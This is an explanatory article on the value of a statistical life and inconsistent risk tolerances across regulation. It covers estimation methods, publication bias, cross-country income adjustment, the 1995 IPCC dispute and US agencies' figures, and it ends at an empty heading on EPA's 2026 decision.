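# Inconsistent Risk Tolerances and Values of a Statistical Life across Regulation

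## What a statistical life is, and how risk rules can be inconsistent

Governments regulate many things that can kill people, including traffic, polluted air, factory machinery, food additives, aircraft and dams. Because safety costs money, officials decide, openly or not, how much danger to leave in each case. Risk tolerance is the level of risk a decision-maker will accept. Some regulators publish theirs as a number. When they don't, outsiders have to infer it from the measures officials adopted and rejected.

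These decisions often clash. Officials in charge of one hazard may require measures that cost tens of millions of dollars for every death they prevent, while officials at another agency don't take a measure that would prevent a death for a small fraction of that. Economists have complained about this for decades, usually calling it inconsistency. The complaint is harder to assess than it looks, because people use the word for several different mismatches, and fixing one can make another worse.

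### One expected death

Few safety rules save identifiable people. When a rule reduces an air pollutant, everyone who breathes it has a slightly lower chance of dying each year. Some of those people would have died without the rule, but nobody will ever know which ones. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), such policies make an early death a little less likely for each individual without assuring anyone of avoiding one. Analysts add up these small reductions across the population.

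A statistical life is a unit for counting the deaths a measure prevents. It equals one expected death, prevented by slightly lowering the risk for many people whom no one can name in advance. If a measure spares each of 100,000 people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year, it saves 100,000 × 1/100,000, or one statistical life. "Expected" here means an average over many repetitions. If the individual chances are independent, the measure will prevent no deaths in about 37 years out of 100, exactly one in another 37, and two or more in the rest.

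The value of a statistical life (VSL) puts money on this unit. In the illustration that EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* offers to the public, each of 100,000 people would pay $100, on average, to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million, and together they can expect one death fewer. So:

VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

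Willingness to pay is the most that a person would give up for the benefit. The VSL is therefore a rate of exchange between money and small risks, which analysts quote in a very large unit. The same people would pay about $10 for each one-in-a-million cut in their risk, which is the same rate in a smaller unit. EPA once proposed to use this smaller unit and to replace the phrase "value of statistical life" with "value of mortality risk reduction", because the old phrase sounds like the price of a person's life. The change would not have affected the theory, the data or the total benefits of any given rule. The old name is still in general use. The US Department of Transportation (DOT), for instance, gives its current VSL as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Economists estimate such figures mainly from surveys and from the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs.

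A rate of this kind holds only for small changes in risk. EPA says that its rules typically lower a person's risk by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. At the rate in the example, a reduction of that size would be worth $10,000 to each person, an amount that would already strain many household budgets. To avoid certain death, the same rate implies that an ordinary person would pay $10 million, which is more than almost anyone has.

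### What the figure does not measure

The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) is misread in several ways, including as the price of a particular person's life. EPA states that the VSL does not estimate what any individual or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and societies spend money to rescue trapped miners and lost sailors without consulting it.

The value of a statistical life measures how much of their own money people would give up for their own safety, not what anyone is worth. It therefore rises with income, and it also differs by age, gender and race, as Kniesner and Viscusi (2022) point out in *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs*. A cleaner who would pay $40 where a surgeon would pay $400 has less money to spare. The difference doesn't imply that her death matters a tenth as much. US agencies mostly avoid the issue by applying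 one average figure to everyone.

Confusing the VSL with compensation has done more practical harm. Courts award damages after a death for what the survivors have lost, which is largely the dead person's earnings. The VSL measures what people would pay beforehand to make their own deaths less likely, and most people want to stay alive for reasons beyond their salary. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, made this distinction in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which used a benchmark of about £1 million. HSE warned that this "value of preventing a fatality", as the VSL is called in Britain, was neither a court's valuation of a real person nor the compensation due for losing one.

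The economist W. Kip Viscusi told Merrefield, in *How the US government assigns monetary value to human life*, that until about 1980 American agencies valued deaths much as wrongful-death settlements do, by lost earnings and perhaps some medical costs and pain and suffering. They called the result the "cost of death", and it came to a few hundred thousand dollars. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule on hazardous chemicals at work, its costs exceeded its benefits on this basis, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rejected it. The government brought in Viscusi to examine the dispute, and he used a VSL of three to four million dollars instead. This raised the estimated benefits about tenfold, above the costs. Viscusi, describing events he took part in, says the White House approved the rule the day after it received his analysis.

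### Three things that can fail to match

OSHA's chemical rule depended on the official value, the figure analysts use when they estimate a rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. Agencies can use different figures because OMB's central instructions, Circular A-4 of 2003, noted that academic studies had produced values from $1 million to $10 million but did not specify which to use (Congressional Research Service, *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*). An agency can also use no figure at all. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting money values on the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone. The Harvard researcher Lisa Robinson criticises this decision because leaving the gains out makes them look like zero (*Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*). Mismatched official values are the easiest inconsistency to fix,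 at least in principle, because a government can choose one number.

Even if all agencies used the same VSL, the cost per life saved could still vary widely among the rules they adopt. That cost is the net cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths analysts expect it to prevent. An agency may use a VSL of $10 million and still adopt a rule that costs $50 million per death prevented, or decline to adopt one that would cost $1 million. Sometimes the law is the reason, as EPA notes that some environmental statutes, such as the Clean Air Act's provisions on air quality standards, forbid it to weigh benefits against costs. HSE accepted that the cost of preventing a fatality under a particular measure might reasonably be "very different" from its official value, since cost-benefit analysis was only one of several factors in its decisions.

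Residual risk is the risk of death that remains once a rule is in force. Its natural measure is individual risk, the chance that one exposed person dies from the hazard in a year, because that is what the exposed person cares about. Individual risk can't be inferred from the official value or the cost per life saved, since people may be nearly safe under a cheap rule and still in considerable danger under a very expensive one.

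So a critic who calls two rules inconsistent may mean that analysts valued the deaths differently, that the rules cost different amounts per death prevented, or that they left people at different levels of risk. A government generally cannot remove the last two differences at the same time.

### Two hazards and one cut-off

Suppose hazards A and B each threaten a separate group of 1 million people and kill 100 people a year in each group. The hazards differ only in what engineers can do about them. The government adopts every measure that costs $10 million or less per death prevented and rejects the rest.

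| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year with no rule | 100 | 100 |
| Cheaper measures | 90 deaths at $1 million each | 10 deaths at $5 million each |
| Dearer measures | 10 deaths at $50 million each | 90 deaths at $50 million each |
| Yearly spending under the cut-off | $90 million | $50 million |
| Deaths that remain | 10 | 90 |
| Residual risk per person per year | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 |

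The government will spend up to $10 million to prevent an expected death in either group, but a person who lives with hazard B faces nine times the risk of a person who lives with hazard A.

Reducing the risk from B to A's level means preventing 80 more deaths a year at $50 million each, which costs a further $4 billion a year. The risks are then equal but the willingness to spend is not, because the government pays $50 million to prevent a death from B and refuses to pay that much to prevent any of the ten deaths that A still causes. The government could also equalise the risks by relaxing the rule on A until A also causes 90 deaths a year. That would save $80 million a year and cause 80 more deaths. Nobody would propose this, so equal risk can hardly be anyone's only goal.

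Moving the cut-off does not help much. Below $1 million, the government does nothing about either hazard, and both groups stay at 10 in 100,000. At $50 million, it eliminates both hazards, at a cost of $5.14 billion a year. At any cut-off in between, the two groups face different risks. The two kinds of equality coincide at every cut-off only if the hazards start at the same level and cost the same to reduce at each step, which is seldom true of real hazards.

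People who study risk regulation disagree about which kind of equality fairness requires. HSE describes an "equity-based" criterion, under which everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice this sets a ceiling on individual risk, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits. A "utility-based" criterion instead compares the cost of each further measure with what it achieves. HSE reports the objections that ceilings can push regulators towards unrealistic worst-case scenarios, and so towards disproportionate costs, and that cost comparisons put no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. HSE's own framework keeps a ceiling and weighs costs against risks below it. In the example, a ceiling of 5 in 100,000 would leave the rule on A unchanged and add $2 billion a year to the cost of B.

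In *Risk Equity*, Viscusi (2000) argues that fairness should mean equal trade-offs between money and risk rather than equal levels of risk. The government would then pay the same for a given reduction in risk, whoever faces it and whatever its source. He and Kniesner later added that people's risks differ for many reasons, including the jobs they take, the neighbourhoods they choose and whether they smoke or climb mountains, so it is hard to say which differences a government should erase. That argument is more persuasive for risks people choose, such as climbing, than for the arsenic exposure of people who lived near a smelter before anyone had measured it. Kniesner and Viscusi would make an exception to the single value when the people a rule protects also pay for it, as airline passengers do through their fares. They would then base the value on what those people are willing to pay.

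### Why the last life saved should cost the same everywhere

Viscusi also claims that equal trade-offs save more lives, which follows from arithmetic when the budget is fixed. In the example, the $10 million cut-off prevents 100 deaths a year, 90 from A and 10 from B, for $140 million. If the government had to spend the same $140 million in a way that left both groups at equal risk, it could prevent only about 23 deaths a year, between 11 and 12 from each hazard, because nearly all the money would go on B.

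If one programme spent $50 million to prevent its last death, and another could prevent one more for $1 million, then moving $50 million from the first to the second loses one life and saves up to fifty. Some transfer of this kind will save lives on balance until the last life saved costs the same in every programme.

Let Lᵢ(xᵢ) be the number of deaths prevented by spending xᵢ on hazard i, and suppose that each further death costs more to prevent than the one before. A fixed budget prevents the most deaths when the slope Lᵢ′(xᵢ) has the same value λ for every hazard that receives any money. The marginal cost per life saved is then 1/λ for each of those hazards. Where costs rise in jumps, as they do for A and B, the marginal costs cannot be made exactly equal, so the rule becomes a common cut-off. No measure that the government adopts should cost more per life saved than one it leaves undone.

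This assumes that saving the most lives is the right aim and that somebody holds a single budget. Critics of the principle dispute the first assumption because they think it also matters who bears a risk and how. The second is mostly untrue of regulation. Its costs reach people as higher prices and sometimes as taxes, and no treasurer can take $50 million from the makers of scaffolding and spend it on crash barriers. The nearest substitute for a single budget is a common cut-off, which need not mean less regulation. In the UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, officials expected wider use of evidence-based values to increase activity against some risks and to curb it where the benefits did not justify the costs.

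The principle concerns marginal cost, the cost of the last life saved, but people often state it as if it concerned the average. The US Department of Agriculture's *Where Should the Money Go* does so when it says that under efficient funding the amount spent to save one life "should be similar across programs". As a statement about averages, this is false. Under the $10 million cut-off, the average cost per life saved is $1 million for hazard A and $5 million for hazard B, yet moving money from one to the other would not save more lives. An official who saw only those averages might move B's $50 million to A, where saving a life looks five times cheaper. But A's cheap measures are already in place, so the money would save only one more person from A, while ten more people would die of B.

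Averages can also hide waste within a single rule. A rule that prevented all 100 deaths from hazard A would cost $590 million, or $5.9 million per death, and would pass a $10 million test. But $500 million of that would go toward preventing the last ten deaths, at $50 million each. An analyst will notice this only by also costing a weaker version of the rule and comparing the stronger version's extra cost with the extra deaths it prevents.

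## How the value of a statistical life is estimated and carried between countries

The calculations so far assumed a VSL of about $10 million. A small reduction in the risk of death has no listed price, so analysts estimate the VSL from people's actual choices, such as taking a dangerous job ("revealed preference"), or from surveys ("stated preference"). With either method, estimates can differ tenfold between studies. Most of the evidence comes from rich countries, so analysts elsewhere usually take a rich country's figure and scale it down.

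### Wages and the risk of dying at work

Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 more a year. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives a VSL of $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000), or $10 million.

Real jobs are never so neatly matched, so economists do the matching statistically. They take a large sample of workers, give each one the fatality rate of his or her occupation and industry, and fit a wage equation, usually of this form:

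ln(wage) = a + b × fatality risk + c × injury risk + d × other traits + error

The other traits include schooling, experience, region and the compensation that injured workers can claim. The coefficient b is the proportional rise in pay for one more unit of fatal risk, with everything else in the equation held constant. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) explains how to convert b into a VSL by multiplying it by the average wage and scaling the result up to a year's pay and one expected death. If risk is measured in deaths per 10,000 workers a year, a b of 0.02 means 2% more pay for one more death per 10,000. On an average wage of $25 an hour, that is 50 cents an hour, or $1,000 over a 2,000-hour working year. Multiplying $1,000 by 10,000 again gives a VSL of $10 million.

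The estimate therefore depends on separating a pay difference of about 2% from the effects of schooling, skill, location and luck, all of which are far larger. A b of 0.01 gives a VSL of $5 million, while 0.03 gives $15 million.

Errors in the risk figures matter for the same reason. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) point out in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* that an industry-wide average for construction assigns the same risk to an administrative assistant and a forklift operator. Random errors of this kind tend to push b, and therefore the VSL, towards zero. American researchers can use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a complete count of deaths at work, but most countries have no data of that quality.

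The same logic works for purchases, where people pay for safety instead of accepting money for danger. Viscusi told Merrefield that he has looked at whether safer cars cost more and whether houses near hazardous waste sites cost less.

### Objections to the wage method

Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, noisy or far from home. If the equation leaves those traits out, b includes the extra pay for them and the VSL is too high. The VSL can also be too low, because people who could earn well anywhere often use that advantage to get a job that is both safe and well paid. This lowers b, sometimes below zero. Viscusi and Masterman had to exclude 72 negative estimates from their analysis. Taken literally, those estimates would mean that workers give up pay to run a higher risk of death.

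Economists try to reduce this bias by controlling for more traits or by following the same people as they change jobs. Viscusi and Masterman found lower VSLs in studies that controlled for non-fatal injuries, but fewer than 40% of the estimates they collected included that control. No data set describes a job completely, so some bias must remain, and nobody can be sure of its direction.

Workers may also not know how dangerous their jobs are. Suppose a job pays an extra $1,000 for an added risk of death of 1 in 10,000. An analyst using the true risk would report a value of $10 million per statistical life. If the workers believe the added risk is only half that, the value they actually place on a statistical life is $20 million. If they believe it is twice the true risk, the value is $5 million. The method can still be useful if workers' beliefs roughly match the true risks. But if workers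 cannot tell dangerous jobs from safe ones at all, any wage premium in the data must come from something else.

Weak bargaining power has a similar effect. A worker with no other offer may take a dangerous job for no extra pay. Defenders of the method reply that even an employer who can hold down every wage in town has to pay more to move people from the warehouse to the blasting crew. This reply is persuasive only where workers have a choice of jobs. If the objection is right, the wage-based VSL is too low. People who choose dangerous work probably mind danger less than most, which would also make the estimate too low. Both points give critics who think the method devalues life a reason to want the figure raised.

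### Asking people what they would pay

A survey avoids several of these problems because the researcher states the risk. In a typical survey, the researcher might tell a respondent that her chance of dying from some cause this year is 5 in 10,000 and that a safety programme would reduce it to 4 in 10,000. The researcher then asks whether she would pay a given price for the programme, and varies the price across respondents. The analyst estimates the average willingness to pay from the share who accept at each price. If that average is $500, the VSL is $500 ÷ (1/10,000), or $5 million.

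Researchers can write survey questions to fit the policy and ask them of retired people or anyone else whom wage data miss. The drawback is that no money changes hands, which is why Viscusi and Masterman prefer wage studies.

A more serious worry is that respondents may not understand the numbers. Someone who would pay $500 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 should pay close to $1,000 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000, as long as both sums are small relative to her income. Researchers check this with a scope test, in which they offer reductions of different sizes to different people, or to the same people at different points. Suppose respondents would pay an average of $500 for the smaller reduction but only $600 for the larger one. The first figure implies a VSL of $5 million and the second a VSL of $3 million, even though the questions differed only in the size of the reduction.

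Robinson and colleagues examined 18 surveys from countries that had been poor or middle-income at some time in the previous 20 years. Ten included a scope test, which checks whether people offer more money for a larger reduction in risk. In six of those, people offered significantly more, but often less than proportionally more. So only a third of the surveys showed that the amounts rise with the size of the reduction, and the VSL requires them to rise in proportion. Robinson and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that respondents misread small probabilities, and they recommend teaching materials and comprehension checks. If people instead value a large cut in risk hardly more than a small one, governments should favour programmes that reduce risk less.

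### How far the estimates disagree

EPA bases its standard VSL on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from labour markets and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, with a mean of $10.7 million. Some of the widest gaps are between estimates from the same research. Moore and Viscusi's 1988 research produced estimates of $5.6 million and $16.35 million. Kniesner and Leeth (1991) estimated $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. Japanese workers are unlikely to have valued their safety nearly thirteen times as highly as American workers did. EPA warns that most of the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error and may reflect obsolete preferences.

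Larger reviews narrow the range somewhat. Viscusi and Aldy (2003) covered more than 60 studies from ten countries, and three quarters of their estimates were below about $10 million in 2000 dollars. Banzhaf (2022) pooled earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and estimated $8 million for the United States in 2019 dollars, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14 million.

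The most ambitious effort comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) pools 2,449 estimates from 156 studies published since 2009. The method gives more weight to precise estimates and accounts for the fact that results from the same study or technique tend to be similar. According to the chapter *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, the average was $7.2 million in American studies, $7.6 million in European Union studies and $0.9 million in studies from low- and middle-income countries, all in 2022 dollars.

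Surveys do not consistently give higher or lower values than wage studies. In the regressions in OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, the most common type of survey, which asks about a single price, gives values roughly $2 million lower than wage studies. In Canada, Ginbo and colleagues (2023) found that surveys gave values about twice as high as those from observed behaviour. A government that picks a method because it trusts real choices or tailored questions more cannot know in advance whether that method will give the higher value.

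### The results that nobody published

The published estimates may also be a biased sample. Suppose the true VSL is $3 million. Estimates from large, precise studies will mostly fall near $3 million, while those from small, noisy studies will range from well below zero to $15 million or more. A researcher who gets a negative VSL will suspect a mistake and try another specification, and a journal may reject the paper if she doesn't. The noisy estimates that are published will then be mostly high, which raises the average.

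This leaves a visible trace, because among published studies the imprecise ones report higher values. Analysts can test for it by fitting

VSL in study j = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error in study j) + error

If β₁ is positive, noisier studies report higher values, and β₀ is the value we would expect from a perfectly precise study. In the work that the OECD reviews, corrections by Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012) cut the average from wage studies by 70 to 80%, and those by Masterman and Viscusi (2020) cut the average from surveys by 90%. Cuts of this size would reduce a $10 million value to between $1 million and $3 million.

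The OECD did not correct for publication bias. It argues that the tests cannot show why noisy studies report higher values, and that the absence of negative results does not prove that anyone suppressed them, because many surveys rule out negative answers by design. It also had to derive some missing standard errors from the estimates themselves, so those standard errors cannot be used in the test. These are fair reasons to doubt the exact size of the corrections. The OECD also points out that no existing official guidance corrects for publication bias, but this shows only that governments have all failed to address the problem. Even a correction half as large as the one for wage studies would reduce $10 million to between $6 million and $6.5 million.

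Viscusi responds to selective publication by setting aside most of the literature. He argues that it distorts estimates most where the risk data are poor, and that it has little effect on studies using the American census of workplace deaths. Those studies give an average VSL of $11.1 million before correction for selective publication and $9.6 million after it, about 14% less, and he and Masterman use the corrected figure. They are especially suspicious of wage studies from other countries. In their sample, the average VSL is $13 million in American studies and $15.6 million in foreign ones, although the foreign workers earned about a third less. They attribute this to researchers abroad treating the American figures as a guide to what is plausible and publishing accordingly. They conclude that other countries would do better to import the American value and adjust it than to rely on their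 own studies.

### Adjusting for income

Taking a value from one population and adjusting it for another is called benefit transfer. The usual formula for moving a VSL from country A to country B is:

VSL_B = VSL_A × (income_B ÷ income_A)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. If the base country's VSL is $10 million and a second country has one tenth of its income, the second country's VSL is about $3.16 million when e is 0.5, $1 million when e is 1, and about $316,000 when e is 1.5.

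The VSL has to be adjusted for income between countries if it is to describe what people would pay. An American VSL of $10 million means paying $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which is a year's income or more in the poorest countries. When the income elasticity, e, is 1, people give up the same share of income for the same risk reduction, so if a person on $60,000 pays $1,000, a person on $6,000 pays $100. When e is 1.5, the poorer person pays only about $32, because food and rent take a larger share of her income.

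Viscusi and Masterman estimated the elasticity e by comparing VSLs with incomes across 68 labour market studies. After correcting for publication bias, they found about 0.5 within the United States and 1.1 elsewhere, and they recommend 1 for transfers between countries. The choice of elasticity matters most for the poorest countries. With an elasticity of 1, the average VSL in low-income countries is $107,000. With the American elasticity it is $931,000, and with an elasticity of 2, which some of their results for the lowest VSLs suggest, it is $1,000. Their evidence from outside the United States covers 13 countries, all rich except India and Pakistan, so we cannot tell from it which of these estimates is closest.

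Robinson and colleagues searched 172 countries for evidence from poorer places and found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, none of which was still low-income. They excluded 12 of the 27 estimates in those studies because the VSL was implausibly high or low relative to national income per head. The other 15 implied an average elasticity of 1.5 when compared with an American base. That average depends partly on how they screened the estimates. One of their tests was that a poorer country's VSL should not be a larger multiple of its income than the American one, so any estimate that passed had to imply an elasticity of at least 1. They also excluded the lowest VSLs, which would have raised the average if kept.

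One recommendation is that analysts calculate the VSL in three ways: by taking the US value, 160 times US income per head, and adjusting it for the difference in income with an elasticity of 1.5; by multiplying local income per head by 160; and by multiplying it by 100, the ratio in earlier OECD guidance. For a country with an income of $1,000 per head, these give roughly $21,000, $160,000 and $100,000. The first method has a floor of 20 times local income per head, on the reasoning that people should value their remaining lives at no less than their expected future earnings.

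The OECD's current guidance, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, uses an income elasticity of 1, with 0.5 as a check for rich countries and 1.5 for the rest. Tanzania's VSL comes to about $240,000, or $127,000 with an elasticity of 1.5. Luxembourg's is $19.2 million, or $12.1 million with an elasticity of 0.5. Because the OECD starts from different base values for richer and poorer countries, the estimates jump at the threshold between the two groups. A country with GDP of $13,485 per head would get $1.7 million if it counted as high-income and $1.1 million if it did not. The OECD suggests averaging the two figures.

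The choice of income measure alone can change the estimate severalfold. Malawi's income per head in 2015 was $340 at market exchange rates but $1,120 after adjusting for its lower prices. With an elasticity of 1, the second figure gives a value of a statistical life more than three times as high as the first, though the choice between them has nothing to do with how Malawians feel about risk. Viscusi and Masterman use exchange rates, while Robinson and colleagues adjust for prices.

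### What governments use

Income explains less of the differences between countries' official values than one might expect. The table compares the values governments used around 2015 with those Viscusi and Masterman obtained by scaling the American VSL to each country's income.

| Country | Official value | American value scaled by income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $9 million to $10 million (2015) | $9.6 million (base) |
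| Australia | $2.7 million (2014) | $10.3 million |
| United Kingdom | $2.3 million (2015, transport) | $7.4 million |
| Colombia | $1.1 million (2008, water sanitation) | $1.2 million |

If income alone determined the value of a statistical life, Britain's would have been about three-quarters of the American value, but it was about a quarter. Britain was around six times as rich as Colombia but used a value only about twice as high. Other factors, such as which studies officials relied on and when they last revised the figure, must therefore explain most of Britain's gap with the United States and all of Australia's.

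The American figure has since risen. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central value for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The department still starts from a literature review's midpoint of $9 million in 2013 and updates it for inflation and earnings, so the increase reflects no new evidence about how people value risk.

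The OECD recommends $8.4 million for the European Union, almost the same as its $8.5 million for the United States, although Americans have considerably higher incomes. Its 2012 guidance for the EU comes to only $5.1 million after updating for inflation and growth. The increase of about two-thirds reflects changes in the OECD's evidence and methods rather than in how much Europeans value their safety. The OECD used newer studies, added wage studies to a base that had consisted entirely of surveys, and switched from the median to the mean.

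### The IPCC dispute and the case for one world value

Valuing deaths differently between countries caused an open dispute in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was finishing its second major report. A chapter on the social costs of climate change, whose lead authors included the British economist David Pearce, summarised studies that valued deaths by willingness to pay. One study, by Samuel Fankhauser, valued a death in a rich country at $1.5 million and a death in a poor country at $100,000. Campaigners and the governments of several developing countries objected that the chapter treated one European as the equal of fifteen poor people. The authors would not change their figures. Governments had to approve the summary for policymakers, and they used it to distance themselves from the chapter and to record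 that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

The economists' defence was that what people would pay for safety is different from what they are worth. This is a good defence within one country. If Tanzania's government had to spend up to $10 million for each death a road safety programme prevented, it would take that money from people who would rather spend most of it on food, schooling or cheaper ways of staying alive. A low VSL avoids making them pay more for safety than they would choose to.

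The defence is much weaker when harm crosses a border. If power stations in a rich country cause deaths in a poor one, the victims are not deciding how to spend their own money. Suppose the owners could install filters that would prevent these deaths for $3 million each. At a VSL of $10 million for the rich country and $1 million for the poor one, an analyst would recommend the filters if the smoke reached people in the rich country and reject them if it reached people in the poor one. People in the poor country might prefer $2 million in cash for each expected death to the filters. That would be a reason to pay them, but a cost-benefit analysis that rejects the filters does not arrange any payment.

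Another way to reach equal values is to keep the lower VSL for poor people, who would pay less, but weight each dollar by how much good it does them. If an extra dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income, a VSL of $1 million in the poor country represents the same loss of welfare as $10 million in the rich one. Economists call this equity weighting. The OECD leaves it out of its guidance because it sees no agreement on whether or how to do it.

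An analyst who applies a single value to all countries can use an average instead of the rich country's value. The OECD puts the population-weighted world average at $2.7 million. If a rich country has 100 million people and a VSL of $10 million, and a poor one has 400 million people and a VSL of $1 million, their weighted average is $2.8 million. A measure that prevents 10 deaths in the rich country and 40 in the poor one has benefits of $140 million whether the analyst uses separate values or the average. If all 50 prevented deaths are in the poor country, the benefits are $50 million with separate values and still $140 million with the average. If all 50 are in the rich country, separate values give $500 million. Using the average therefore changes the total only when the deaths prevented are not proportional to population, in which case it raises the estimated benefits of protecting the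 poor and lowers those of protecting the rich.

US agencies use one average value of a statistical life for the US population. EPA's science advisers supported raising it as Americans grow richer, but not varying it between richer and poorer Americans. The OECD recommends separate values for different countries by default, and most studies of climate damage use them. The OECD allows that one value may be more appropriate for countries that make policy together, such as EU members, or for a policy on air pollution or climate change that affects many countries.

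## The values US federal agencies use

OMB lets each US agency choose its own VSL. The agencies' values once differed widely but are now much closer. The main dispute of 2026 is over EPA's decision to stop assigning a dollar value to some deaths.

### Current figures

The table gives each value in 2025 dollars. The EPA and Homeland Security values are older figures ($4.8 million in 1990 dollars and $6.3 million in 2008 dollars, respectively) adjusted for consumer price inflation.

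| Agency | Value in 2025 dollars | Evidence | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation (DOT) | $14.2 million | Guidance of 2013, which gave $9.1 million for 2012 | Yearly, for prices and real incomes |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | $14.0 million (low $6.5 million, high $21.3 million) | Literature review with a 2013 base year | Yearly, for prices and real earnings |
| EPA | About $11.8 million | 26 estimates published from 1974 to 1991 | For prices |
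| Homeland Security | About $9.4 million | Wage studies, in a report of 2008 for US Customs and Border Protection | No department-wide policy as of 2010 |

DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) keeps the 2013 method and updates only the price and income inputs. HHS takes its low and high values from the ends of the range in its literature review. It also assumes that the VSL will keep rising with real earnings, by 1.117% a year, so Kearsley gives $15.6 million, in 2025 dollars, for a death prevented in 2035. HHS's low and high values span every other figure in the table. A difference of two or three million dollars between agencies is small compared with the uncertainty HHS admits in its estimate.

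Some agencies use values developed by or for other agencies. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the practice in 2010, OSHA had no written policy and had adopted EPA's value because occupational illnesses resemble those EPA regulates. Within Homeland Security in late 2008, the Transportation Security Administration used DOT's $5.8 million, while the Coast Guard used the $6.3 million recommended to another agency in the department.

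### How the figures diverged and converged

Agencies valued deaths mainly by lost earnings until the early 1980s, when Viscusi's analysis of OSHA's chemical rule helped replace that method. Agencies adopted the new values unevenly. EPA's first guidance, in December 1983, referred analysts to workplace studies with values from $0.4 million to $7.0 million in 1982 dollars. DOT recommended $1.5 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 1993. After that it adjusted the value only for inflation, raising it to $3.0 million in 2002, and kept it there for six years.

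EPA's 2000 guidelines recommended a value of $4.8 million in 1990 dollars (about $7.6 million in 2007 dollars), which the agency still uses as its base. Under the two agencies' official guidance, preventing a road death in 2007 was therefore worth about two-fifths as much as preventing a death from pollution. In February 2008, DOT officials conceded that their figure was "seriously out of date" and nearly doubled it to $5.8 million, the average of five studies whose results ranged from $2.6 million to $8.5 million.

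In 2009 DOT valued a statistical life at $6.0 million and EPA at about $7.9 million. In its 2013 guidance, DOT set its value for 2012 at $9.1 million, about 50% more than in 2009, although prices had risen by only about 7%. In 2013 dollars, EPA's value was $8.6 million, DOT's was $9.2 million, and the value HHS later adopted for that year was $9.0 million.

### Which gaps have a reason

The $1.9 million gap in 2009 arose because the agencies relied on different studies. Neither inflation nor income growth explains it, because both values were in 2009 dollars and EPA's was higher even though it left out income growth.

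Income growth explains much of the present gap between EPA's and DOT's values. If EPA's $8.6 million had grown since 2013 at the same rate as DOT's value, it would now be about $13.2 million. The slower growth of EPA's value accounts for $1.4 million of the $2.4 million gap, and the choice of studies accounts for the other $1.0 million. The gap can be smaller in a particular rule because EPA has also adjusted for income growth in its analyses, as Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) point out in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*.

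Other gaps disappear once the figures are in the same year's dollars. OSHA valued a death at $6.8 million in a February 2006 rule and at $6.1 million in a February 2007 rule, but the second figure was in 1999 dollars. OSHA itself converted it to $7.2 million in 2005 dollars.

The hardest gaps to defend arose within single agencies. From 2004, EPA's air office valued most deaths at about $7 million in 2008 dollars, down from nearly $8 million, while its water office used $9 million in one rule and $8.5 million in another. The air office said it was following newer reviews of the wage studies. Its figure was the midpoint between the 25th percentile of estimates in one review and the 75th percentile in another. A co-author of one of the reviews said this formula had no scientific basis. EPA had not sent the number to its science advisers, and eventually returned to the value in its 2000 guidelines.

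### A car roof rule at two values

In May 2009, DOT's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration required stronger car roofs to protect people in rollover crashes. It expected the rule to prevent 135 deaths and 1,065 injuries a year. It counted the injuries as equivalent to another 55 deaths, and reduced the total of 190 to 156 by discounting at 3% a year, which gives later benefits less weight.

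In the most favourable case the agency found a net benefit of $6 million, using $6.1 million for each death prevented. The benefits were therefore 156 × $6.1 million, or about $952 million, and the costs about $946 million. The $6.1 million was DOT's standard $5.8 million plus $300,000 for "economic savings", an addition that the Congressional Research Service did not find in other DOT rules and that the standard value may already have covered. The choice of value decides the result:

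- At DOT's standard $5.8 million, the benefits are $905 million and the rule fails by $41 million.
- At EPA's $7.6 million (in 2007 prices), the benefits are $1,186 million and the rule passes by $240 million.

In less favourable cases, the roofs cost up to $9.8 million per death prevented, and the rule's costs exceed its benefits at either agency's value of a statistical life. Congress had ordered DOT to strengthen the standard, so DOT had to issue a rule whatever the calculation showed.

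At today's values, the same disagreement would arise over any measure that costs between $11.8 million and $14.2 million per death prevented. Many rules fall far outside that range. A 2009 rule on truck brakes cost at most $108,000 per life saved, while a rule on automatic train controls, also ordered by Congress, cost about 20 times its estimated benefits. Replacing EPA's value with DOT's would not change whether either rule's benefits exceed its costs.

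### EPA stops valuing deaths from fine particles and ozone

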